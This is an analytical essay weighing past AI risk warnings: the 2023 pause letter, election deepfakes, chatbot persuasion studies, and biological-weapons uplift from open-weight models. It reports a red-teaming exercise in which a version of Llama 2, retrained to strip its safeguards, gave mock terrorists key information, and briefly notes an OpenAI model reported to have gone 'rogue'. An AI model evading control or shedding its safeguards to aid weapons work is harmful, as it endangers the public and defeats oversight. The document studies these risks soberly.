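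Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models. Fourteen are above its figure for GPT-4, including a Meta model that was still in training, and nine are below it. The estimates are rough. When Epoch inferred computation from test scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it cannot reliably rank models close to GPT-4. But the largest models are clearly above it. Grok-3, from Musk's own company, xAI, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4.

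Training computation is also an incomplete measure of how far the companies went. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are "reasoning" models, which use extra computation to work out an answer, and Epoch could not estimate their training computation from their scores. A pause based on training computation alone could have missed that kind of progress. Some of the larger models were disappointing. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took three times as much computation as GPT-4, but many observers were disappointed when OpenAI released it in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

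### Was the letter wrong about the urgency?

Critics can make a fair case from the signatories' own words. OpenAI had written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." They considered the next generation of models dangerous enough for governments to halt the industry's most advanced work. Companies then trained that generation without the pause or the protocols the letter called for, and no catastrophe followed. If the world had needed those six months to make GPT-4's successors safe, something should have gone badly wrong without them.

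Other objections from 2023 did not depend on later events. Bailey argued that waiting until developers were confident of good effects would require "nearly perfect foresight", which people don't have. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to readers of the online school DeepLearning.AI, called the pause "ill-advised" and said it had received far more attention than it deserved.

Signatories answer that they were asking for time to prepare, not forecasting a disaster from the next model. The letter's text supports this. It asks governments for measures that would take years to put in place, and it ends by urging society to enjoy "a long AI summer" and not rush "unprepared into a fall". The Future of Life Institute said it was working on the assumption that AGI would come sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

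The signature of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, is good evidence for this reading. He signed the letter although he has long thought forecasts of imminent AGI were badly mistaken, as he recalls in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. A person could want a pause simply because the companies were careless or existing systems were unreliable.

This answer rebuts the charge that the letter was a failed forecast, but not the complaint about its urgency. People who ask for an immediate halt must believe that delay is dangerous, and the signatories appear to have overestimated that danger for GPT-4's immediate successors. According to Analytics India Magazine, some later described the letter as a success because it had started a public debate. That goal is much easier to reach than the letter's stated one, and it is hard to reconcile with a demand for a government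 moratorium.

The case for preparation is harder to dismiss, because protocols that turned out to be unnecessary for the models of 2024 might still have been useful for those of 2026. The institute also believed that the companies would welcome a pause if competition did not prevent it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk have backed Amodei's call for slower development, which makes that belief seem more plausible.

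### The four questions in 2025 and 2026

All four questions begin with "Should we", so no event can prove them wrong. But each presupposes that some harm is possible, and evidence can support or weaken that assumption.

The letter's first question was whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The tools for doing so have improved. Epoch's 2025 list includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo), so the largest models no longer produce only text. According to Clark, people were already mass-producing low-grade machine writing by 2024, though for money rather than political influence. The volume of machine-made material is a poor measure of harm, because propaganda matters only if it changes what people believe or do.

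The signatories asked whether to automate "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". Nothing close to that has happened. The American economy was still adding jobs in May 2026, although a national total can hide losses in particular occupations or among entry-level workers.

The question about replacement concerned minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bailey acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 could already beat people on standardized tests, and its successors are considerably more capable. In early 2026 Marcus still described AGI as a promise "not yet delivered", and companies have released stronger models since. Machines have not replaced humanity, but the signatories wrote "eventually" and gave no date.

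Evidence on the last question, about losing control, has changed the most. In August 2025, Sacks argued that people were still in control of AI, according to Lichtenberg. In July 2026, Trump floated further restrictions after an OpenAI model went "rogue", according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*.

One rogue model is far from the "loss of control of our civilization" that the signatories asked about, but it supports their statement that even the creators of such systems could not reliably control them.

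Semafor also reported an MIT survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. Their definition of catastrophe was broad, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, however, the experts gave a probability and a deadline.

### Who calls it a failed prediction

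Few people who say that AI warnings have failed name the letter. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", but his main point was that no single model had come to dominate the others, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

Reason (2023) made the clearest attempt to link the letter with failed prophecies. On March 30, 2023, a day after the letter made the news, the magazine compared it with the failed forecasts of famine and mass extinction that Bailey would use again in July. It also listed ordinary technological forecasts that had been wrong, such as moon colonies in the 1970s and 10 million driverless cars. The proposed six months had barely started by then, so the letter could not yet have failed.

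Casey Mock, a critic of what he calls "three years of doomer propaganda", came closer in 2026. He wrote that the doomers' forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong", in a passage that Marcus quotes with approval. Those three years began at about the time of the letter, in spring 2023. In that passage, Mock is criticizing Yudkowsky and the wider "doomer community", and he lists no specific forecasts that a reader could check.

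Marcus mainly complained that the warnings had backfired. He argued that by insisting language models would soon change the world, doomers gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Gebru's research institute had objected in 2023 that the letter fed the hype about AI, according to TRT World. Both criticisms concern how the warnings affected the public and officials, so they could be right whether or not the dangers are real.

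## Fears of AI deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The signatories of the pause letter gave no date when they asked about machine-made propaganda, but forecasts about the 2024 elections were tied to upcoming votes in India, Indonesia, Mexico, Britain, the United States and many other countries. Most of these forecasts concerned deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. Tools for cloning a voice or generating a photograph had recently become cheap and easy to use.

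### "May," "could" and "will"

The most quoted forecast appeared in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks for the next two years. Survey respondents scored the severity of each risk, not its probability, from 1 to 7, and false information averaged 4.7. The category covered all false information, whether or not anyone had used AI to make it. When the forum asked separately about threats to individual countries, false information came first in India but sixth in the United States and 11th in Britain.

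The forum wrote cautiously about elections. False information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and "could seriously destabilize" the legitimacy of new governments. Both statements describe possibilities, so they are not predictions. The forum was less cautious elsewhere, writing that synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies" within two years, and that overlapping campaigns would "likely" overwhelm social media companies' defenses. These are dated forecasts, though vaguely worded, and the two-year period ended in January 2026.

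The forum's article for general readers, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), made the bolder claim that false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". Critics have usually quoted this article rather than the longer, more careful report.

Officials and researchers mostly warned about what AI could do to the elections, without predicting that it would happen. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that American experts warned AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, and that intelligence officials published declassified reports on foreign operations already experimenting with AI. In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned that such material could undermine democracy, although, according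 to TechInformed, it had found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023. Journalists used stronger language, such as "misinformation nightmare" and "tech-enabled Armageddon".

### The researchers who expected little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) collected those headlines in *Misinformation reloaded?* and argued that the fears were overblown. They expected AI to have "at best modest effects", and gave separate reasons to doubt that making falsehoods more numerous, more convincing or more personalized would matter.

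They pointed out that the internet already holds far more free misinformation than anyone reads, so additional falsehoods would compete for the same limited attention. The average user sees very little misinformation. A small group of strong partisans and people with low trust in institutions consume most of it, because they look for it. They also noted that Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing fakes. They cited a calculation, based on how much more reliable news than misinformation people see, that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. As for personalized misinformation, they argued that reaching people costs more than writing the messages, and that political advertising has small effects even when campaigns tailor it.

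They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out larger harm elsewhere. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with many people and then feeding them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative".

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a similar prediction when Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023. They thought the hard part of misinformation was distributing it, and that AI did not make distribution easier. Because these skeptics made their predictions before the elections, they deserve more credit than people who called the fears exaggerated only afterward.

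### Counting the fakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan then checked the outcome in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide. They judged whether the maker of each meant to deceive and, for the deceptive cases, estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

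Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak with voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams. A hired actor, video editor or Photoshop expert could have produced a substitute for any of the deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most. In fact, one video in the database turned out to show a stage actor.

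Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the total may be small either because deepfakes were rare or because the database missed many. A German Marshall Fund list had 133 entries, but it started in September 2023. The cost estimates are also for single fakes. At a few hundred dollars each, ten thousand videos would cost millions, so the estimates don't show that mass production would be cheap. The database contains no clear example of mass production.

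The Alan Turing Institute counted only fakes that had gone viral, and confirmed 16 during Britain's general election and 11 in the European elections, according to Carter, in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. In the American presidential campaign it found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). It found no evidence that AI had measurably changed a result in any place it studied, including Taiwan and India. In evidence to the British Parliament, the Institute gave two main reasons: AI fakes were few compared with the false statements that politicians and influencers made themselves, and the people who consumed the fakes often already agreed with the message.

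Meta had the widest view of what people posted. Clegg (2024), the company's president of global affairs, reviewed the year in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*. He said that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way" and that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all misinformation rated by Meta's fact-checking partners, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). As worded, this compares AI fakes on some topics with misinformation on every topic, which would make the share look smaller. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and Meta had an interest in reporting that its defenses had worked.

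All three counts depend on somebody recognizing a fake, so they are most likely to miss the most convincing ones. They also miss nearly all private sharing. The World Economic Forum had expected campaigns to move to closed services such as WhatsApp, where researchers cannot see what people forward. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) explains that the Turing Institute's researchers asked for legal access to platforms' data on disinformation campaigns.

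The counts also don't measure effects on votes. To do that, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and nobody could do that for a whole election. "No evidence" of a changed result therefore rules out a large, obvious effect, but not a shift of a fraction of a point in a close race. The counts do show that known fakes were few compared with ordinary falsehoods, and the flood people had feared would have been hard to miss.

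### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

People who think the fears were justified usually cite three incidents. The earliest was in Slovakia, where a recording spread online two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that someone had used AI to make it. The recording appeared just before a legal ban on campaigning limited what Slovak media could broadcast in reply. Šimečka's party came second to the party of Robert Fico, who became prime minister.

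AI was central to this case, and the recording appeared in the last days of the campaign, as forecasters had feared. Its effect is unknown, because Fico's party had already led many of the polls and no one has separated the recording's influence from that of everything else in those days.

In January 2024, a robocall using an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission issued a $6 million fine to the political consultant who hired him, and a jury acquitted the consultant of felony charges in 2025. A voice impersonator could have recorded the message almost as easily. The call worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them, and Biden still won the primary.

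Romania's case had by far the largest consequences, though it had the least to do with deepfakes. On December 6, 2024, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that relied on networks of accounts and paid influencers. The court mentioned the opaque use of "artificial intelligence", along with undeclared funding, but the published evidence mainly concerned how his supporters had distributed and paid for the campaign. No fabricated video or recording played a decisive part. The annulment was still a radical disruption of an election, of the kind the World Economic Forum had said "may" happen in several countries.

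The forum's firmer forecasts were less accurate. Synthetic content manipulated some individuals, including the targets of scams, but no researcher has shown that it damaged economies or fractured societies by January 2026. The larger part of that forecast failed, as far as anyone can test such loose terms. The forecast that campaigns would overwhelm the platforms also failed, judging by Meta's account, which outsiders could not fully check.

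### Why the effect was small

Propagandists had simpler methods that worked just as well. In American examples from 2024 collected by the News Literacy Project, "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or mislabeled footage, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. An Indian forger cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The availability of these methods explains why AI added little, but not why deception as a whole didn't have a larger effect.

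Limited demand could explain both. If people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, a more realistic video will please supporters but convert few opponents. The Turing Institute's finding about audiences fits this account. So does the view of Schiff, a researcher PolitiFact interviewed, that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring hostility between parties. That hostility may be a serious harm even if nobody changes their vote. Kapoor and Narayanan add that their argument about demand may apply best to polarized countries where the parties are equally good at reaching voters.

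Companies and governments also responded. Clegg credited Meta's defenses, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign, and the fine for the New Hampshire robocall gave imitators a reason to hesitate. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports a broader version of this explanation, finding that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It presents this as an alternative to the accounts of Simon, Altay and Mercier and of Kapoor and Narayanan, who had stressed quality, cost and distribution. Candidates in India and Indonesia, for example, used AI openly and often, and in Indonesia cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general who won the presidency. If fear of punishment held back deceptive fakes, the warnings may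 have helped prevent them.

The remaining explanation is that the technology was immature. Kapoor and Narayanan reject this because they think better tools will not increase demand for falsehood. In *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024), Carr and Köhler of the Munich Security Conference judged that AI campaigns had been "less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected", partly because people exposed the fakes quickly. In Taiwan, for instance, a China-based operation spread deepfake videos about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, but they were soon debunked. If quick exposure depends on visible flaws, it will become harder as the tools improve. Elections since 2024 have begun to test this.

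### The elections of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. Stockwell (2025) wrote in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* that AI tools had "rapidly evolved" since the year before. The title names two concerns newer than fake videos aimed at voters. Romania repeated its presidential election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred, and the centrist mayor of Bucharest won.

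The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 worth of AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle. In the run-up to the American midterms of November 2026, it had identified 220 by early October, worth more than $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, it put the spending at $187 million or more.

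Only about a quarter of the 220 advertisements disclosed their use of AI, according to Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026). One showed Rebecca Cooke, a congressional candidate in Wisconsin, insulting voters in words she never spoke. Another placed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fake family photograph. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reported on other fabrications about defaced Bibles and expensive dinners. Much of the deception now came from American campaigns and their allies, who paid to broadcast it, rather than from the anonymous or foreign forgers that forecasters had expected.

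The advertisements don't seem to have changed many votes. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade anyone. One showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. But Republicans did badly in the election overall, and their candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. The judgment that the advertisements failed is based on strategists' impressions, not on a comparison of voters who saw them with voters who didn't.

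Even so, AI advertising was thousands of times larger in the midterms than in 2024, and the tools had improved, yet no dramatic effect appeared. A shortage of AI material therefore cannot have been the only reason 2024 saw no such effect. It is harder to judge whether a lack of realism was another, since many campaigns chose to make their ads look artificial. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, told KPBS that by 2028 viewers "will not be able to tell the difference". About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising, and some do not require a disclaimer.

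Covert operations also continued. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that some outlets published them. He and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

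*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that some experts worry less about voters believing fakes than about voters no longer believing real evidence. A dishonest politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." Counting fakes does not measure this harm, because the harm can occur without any fake.

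### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a deepfake, which shows many people the same content, a chatbot can argue with one person at a time and answer each objection. Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside a similar possibility as speculative. Researchers from Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute have since tested how well chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 they published four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and later added a follow-up.

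In three of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, and the best could win £1,000.

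| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed.

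The number of claims therefore seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. In a fourth experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to the control group, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Participants were donating part of a £1 bonus, so the stakes were small.

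Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

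These results overturn one reason for expecting little from AI, the assumption that it would persuade no better than people do. A 2023 review that the researchers cite had found this to be true of earlier systems, so the technology was immature in this respect before the 2024 elections. But the other reason, that attention is scarce, still stands, because the participants were paid volunteers and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most voters will give a stranger's political message. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, not votes for candidates.

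The obstacle may be shrinking, since political campaigns reportedly use AI to text with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Disclaimers may not help much, because earlier research found that labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The 2024 record consists mostly of fake images, videos and recordings, so it provides little evidence about this kind of influence.

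### Who cites the election fears as a failure

Clegg, a Meta executive and former British deputy prime minister, told reporters in December 2024 that there was a clear "delta between what was expected and what appeared", according to The Jordan Times' *Meta says no sign of AI bedevilling elections in 2024* (2024). Reason magazine used Kapoor and Narayanan's review to argue against alarm over AI. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the "predicted outsized effects" had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

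None of the White House statements quoted earlier mentions election deepfakes, but Vance discussed a related issue at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, when he criticized Romania's annulment of its presidential election. He said that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong to begin with. He was dismissing the danger of online influence and did not say that a forecast about AI had failed.

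For officials who wanted an example of a failed AI warning, the deepfake forecasts were a better choice than GPT-2 or the pause letter. The forecasts had a deadline, some were worded as certainties ("will"), and skeptics had explained in advance why they would fail. Kapoor and Narayanan also show that the same fear arose before the 2020 election and after the release of several AI tools. Unlike Bailey's list of famines and oil shortages, this record of repeated error concerns one technology and one kind of harm, so it gives people good reason to doubt the next claim that fake videos are about to decide an election.

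## Warnings about open-weight models and biological weapons

Warnings about biological weapons are harder to check than forecasts about the 2024 elections, which anyone could check soon after the vote. Biological attacks are very rare, and most people who gave the warnings described what AI models would be able to do, without predicting that anyone would use them in an attack.

The worry is that a model could tutor someone with no training in biology, and so enlarge the group of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, caused the most concern. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and repair faults.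 It can do none of this once it has published the weights, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### The warnings of 2023

The most precise warning came on July 25, 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of the gaps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. He added that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if those models became powerful enough.

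This conditional forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei gave no figure for "substantial", and he was forecasting a capability, which could arrive without an attack following.

Shorter versions left out some of these qualifications. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he feared such weapons "in as little as two years", the near end of his range. His remarks as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* also lack the condition about guardrails, so a listener could easily have heard a bolder prediction than the one in his written testimony.

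In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, which described an exercise in which volunteers pretending to be terrorists questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Meta's own version usually refused. A version that other developers had retrained to ignore its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for. The researchers then made the boldest claim about open weights, that releasing the weights of future, more capable models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents", however well the developer had safeguarded them, but they gave no date for this.

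The exercise had no control group working with a search engine alone, so it showed that people can remove safeguards but could not establish that Llama 2 gave anyone more information than they could have found online.

The language at the summit was milder. In their summaries for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable chairs wrote that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to do harm, including by designing biological or chemical weapons. They expected the risk to grow as models improved. They singled out open models for "particular concern" because nobody can withdraw one after release. They also wrote that current models posed no existential risk.

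The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* forecast that digital crime would be the main danger up to 2025. It said AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about weapons, but dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (a 95% to 100% probability on its scale) remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. It also expected equipment and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill gained through practice, to remain barriers, though these had been falling and AI might speed up the fall.

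None of these documents contains a forecast that terrorists would carry out an AI-assisted biological attack by a given year. Sacks's later complaint that a Claude demonstration had been "discredited" doesn't fit the record well either. Anthropic gave the Senate only an outline of its findings and offered the details in private, so outsiders could fairly call the findings unverified, but they had no details to refute.

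### Proposals to cap the size of models

Critics have a stronger case against the laws that some campaigners proposed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt collected these proposals in Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's AI politics. Sacks used her research on funding for his "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge. Several of the proposals set a limit on training computation, measured in floating-point operations. Training computation was also suggested as a proxy for the pause letter's GPT-4 threshold.

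| Proposer | Threshold | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety | "above the level of OpenAI GPT-3" | Prohibit development |
| Siméon Campos, SaferAI | Llama 1 | A prohibition, by Weiss-Blatt's account |
| Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade Research | Llama 2 | Government action to prevent release |
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23 operations | Ban open-source models above it |
| Connor Leahy, Conjecture | 10^24 operations | Cap computing power |
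| International Center for Future Generations | 10^25 operations | Prohibit open release |
| Future of Life Institute | 10^25 operations | Strict regulation |

Weiss-Blatt presents these as attempts to ban models that already existed. That is true of the lowest thresholds but an exaggeration for the last row, since the Future of Life Institute asked for regulation rather than a ban and said its threshold would cover fewer than 10 systems.

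The Center for AI Safety's proposal is the easiest to test. Weiss-Blatt says it would have banned Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and the arithmetic mostly supports her claim. Gopal and colleagues give the training time of the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, as 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so training used at most about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Chips in large training runs usually run at less than half their maximum speed, so the true figure is probably around 8 × 10^23.

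A common rule of thumb gives the same result. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. Meta used about 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, more than eight times the proposed limit. The 13-billion-parameter version, at about 1.6 × 10^23, would also have been illegal to release. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, took about 8.4 × 10^22, which is below the limit.

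Meta released all three. Within two days, according to Gopal and colleagues, developers had published versions of the smallest one with its safeguards removed. The worry about safeguards was right, though the cap would not have prevented this case. But no biological attack has been publicly traced to Llama 2 in the three years since, and its successors are far more capable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight models of 2026 only about six months behind the best closed ones.

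Weiss-Blatt writes that all the proposed prohibitions "claimed that past thresholds would bring DOOM". The proposals she quotes do not support this. A proposed legal limit is a policy demand, and the person proposing it may set it well below the level they believe is dangerous, for at least two reasons. First, a government cannot recall an open-weight model, so it has to act before the danger arrives. Second, training methods keep improving. Amodei told the Senate that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. If that pace held for ten years, efficiency would rise roughly a thousandfold, and 10^23 operations would achieve what took 10^26 at the start.

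Licensing schemes require even fewer assumptions about any particular model, because officials can examine a model and approve it. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, wanted a federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier development so that officials could "identify and respond to risks".

A threshold is not a prediction, but it does rest on a judgment that models just above the line are risky enough to justify going without them. For Llama 2 that judgment looks wrong. The ban would have deprived businesses, researchers and hobbyists of a widely used model, and it is hard to name any harm it would have prevented. The venture capitalist Rohit Krishnan wrote "Imagine if we had done this!!" in a comment Weiss-Blatt quotes, and he has a point about the lowest thresholds. He also complained that the line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". That describes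 the 10^25 proposals better, but they would not have covered Llama 2, so we can learn little about them from its history.

The US government chose to wait for evidence before restricting open models. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications, recommended that officials monitor the models, build the capacity to respond quickly and keep the option of restricting them later.

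In 2023 there was little evidence on whether open models would help people make biological weapons. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and found that none gave good support. The best were statements by Anthropic based on data that no outsider could see, and the rest traced back to one experiment without a control group. One reader replied, agreeing that current models didn't seem very helpful to terrorists and that the research was sloppy, but thought the essay understated the case for risk. Neither side could point to a controlled test of what novices with AI could do in a laboratory.

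### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that test in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five harmless laboratory tasks, which together stood in for the skills needed to build a virus. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, four hours on how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

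The companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers, were off. This makes the trial a reasonable stand-in for a test of an open-weight model of the same ability.

The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished for the difference to show that AI helped or hindered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

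The detailed results look somewhat better for AI. Participants with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap on that task was statistically significant. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

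Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.3, also with a wide interval. If the internet group's 6.6% success rate rose by that factor, about two more people in every hundred would succeed.

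People who had expected a large effect were wrong about these models. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks. Nearly everyone in both groups failed to finish them. This is also consistent with the British forecast that tacit knowledge would still be an obstacle in 2025, although growing cells, a skill thought to require a teacher, turned out to be easier than expected.

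The trial cannot rule out a meaningful effect because only nine of its 153 participants succeeded, which leaves very little to compare. Hong and colleagues calculated afterward that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial also used models that are now dated. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. On one core task, the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not recognize as wrong, and a more accurate model would remove that obstacle. Users may also get better at working with the models. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, although those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells. For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their result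 as an estimate of the worst case. As of October 2026, nobody has published a comparable trial with models released in 2026.

However, the trial was simpler than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the steps into a single project. A real attacker would have to do both, so success in the trial does not show that someone could build a weapon.

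All of this concerns novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, in which case AI might help experts much more than it helped these undergraduates. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to take over running specialized biological software within a few years. Most of that software is open-source and has no safeguards.

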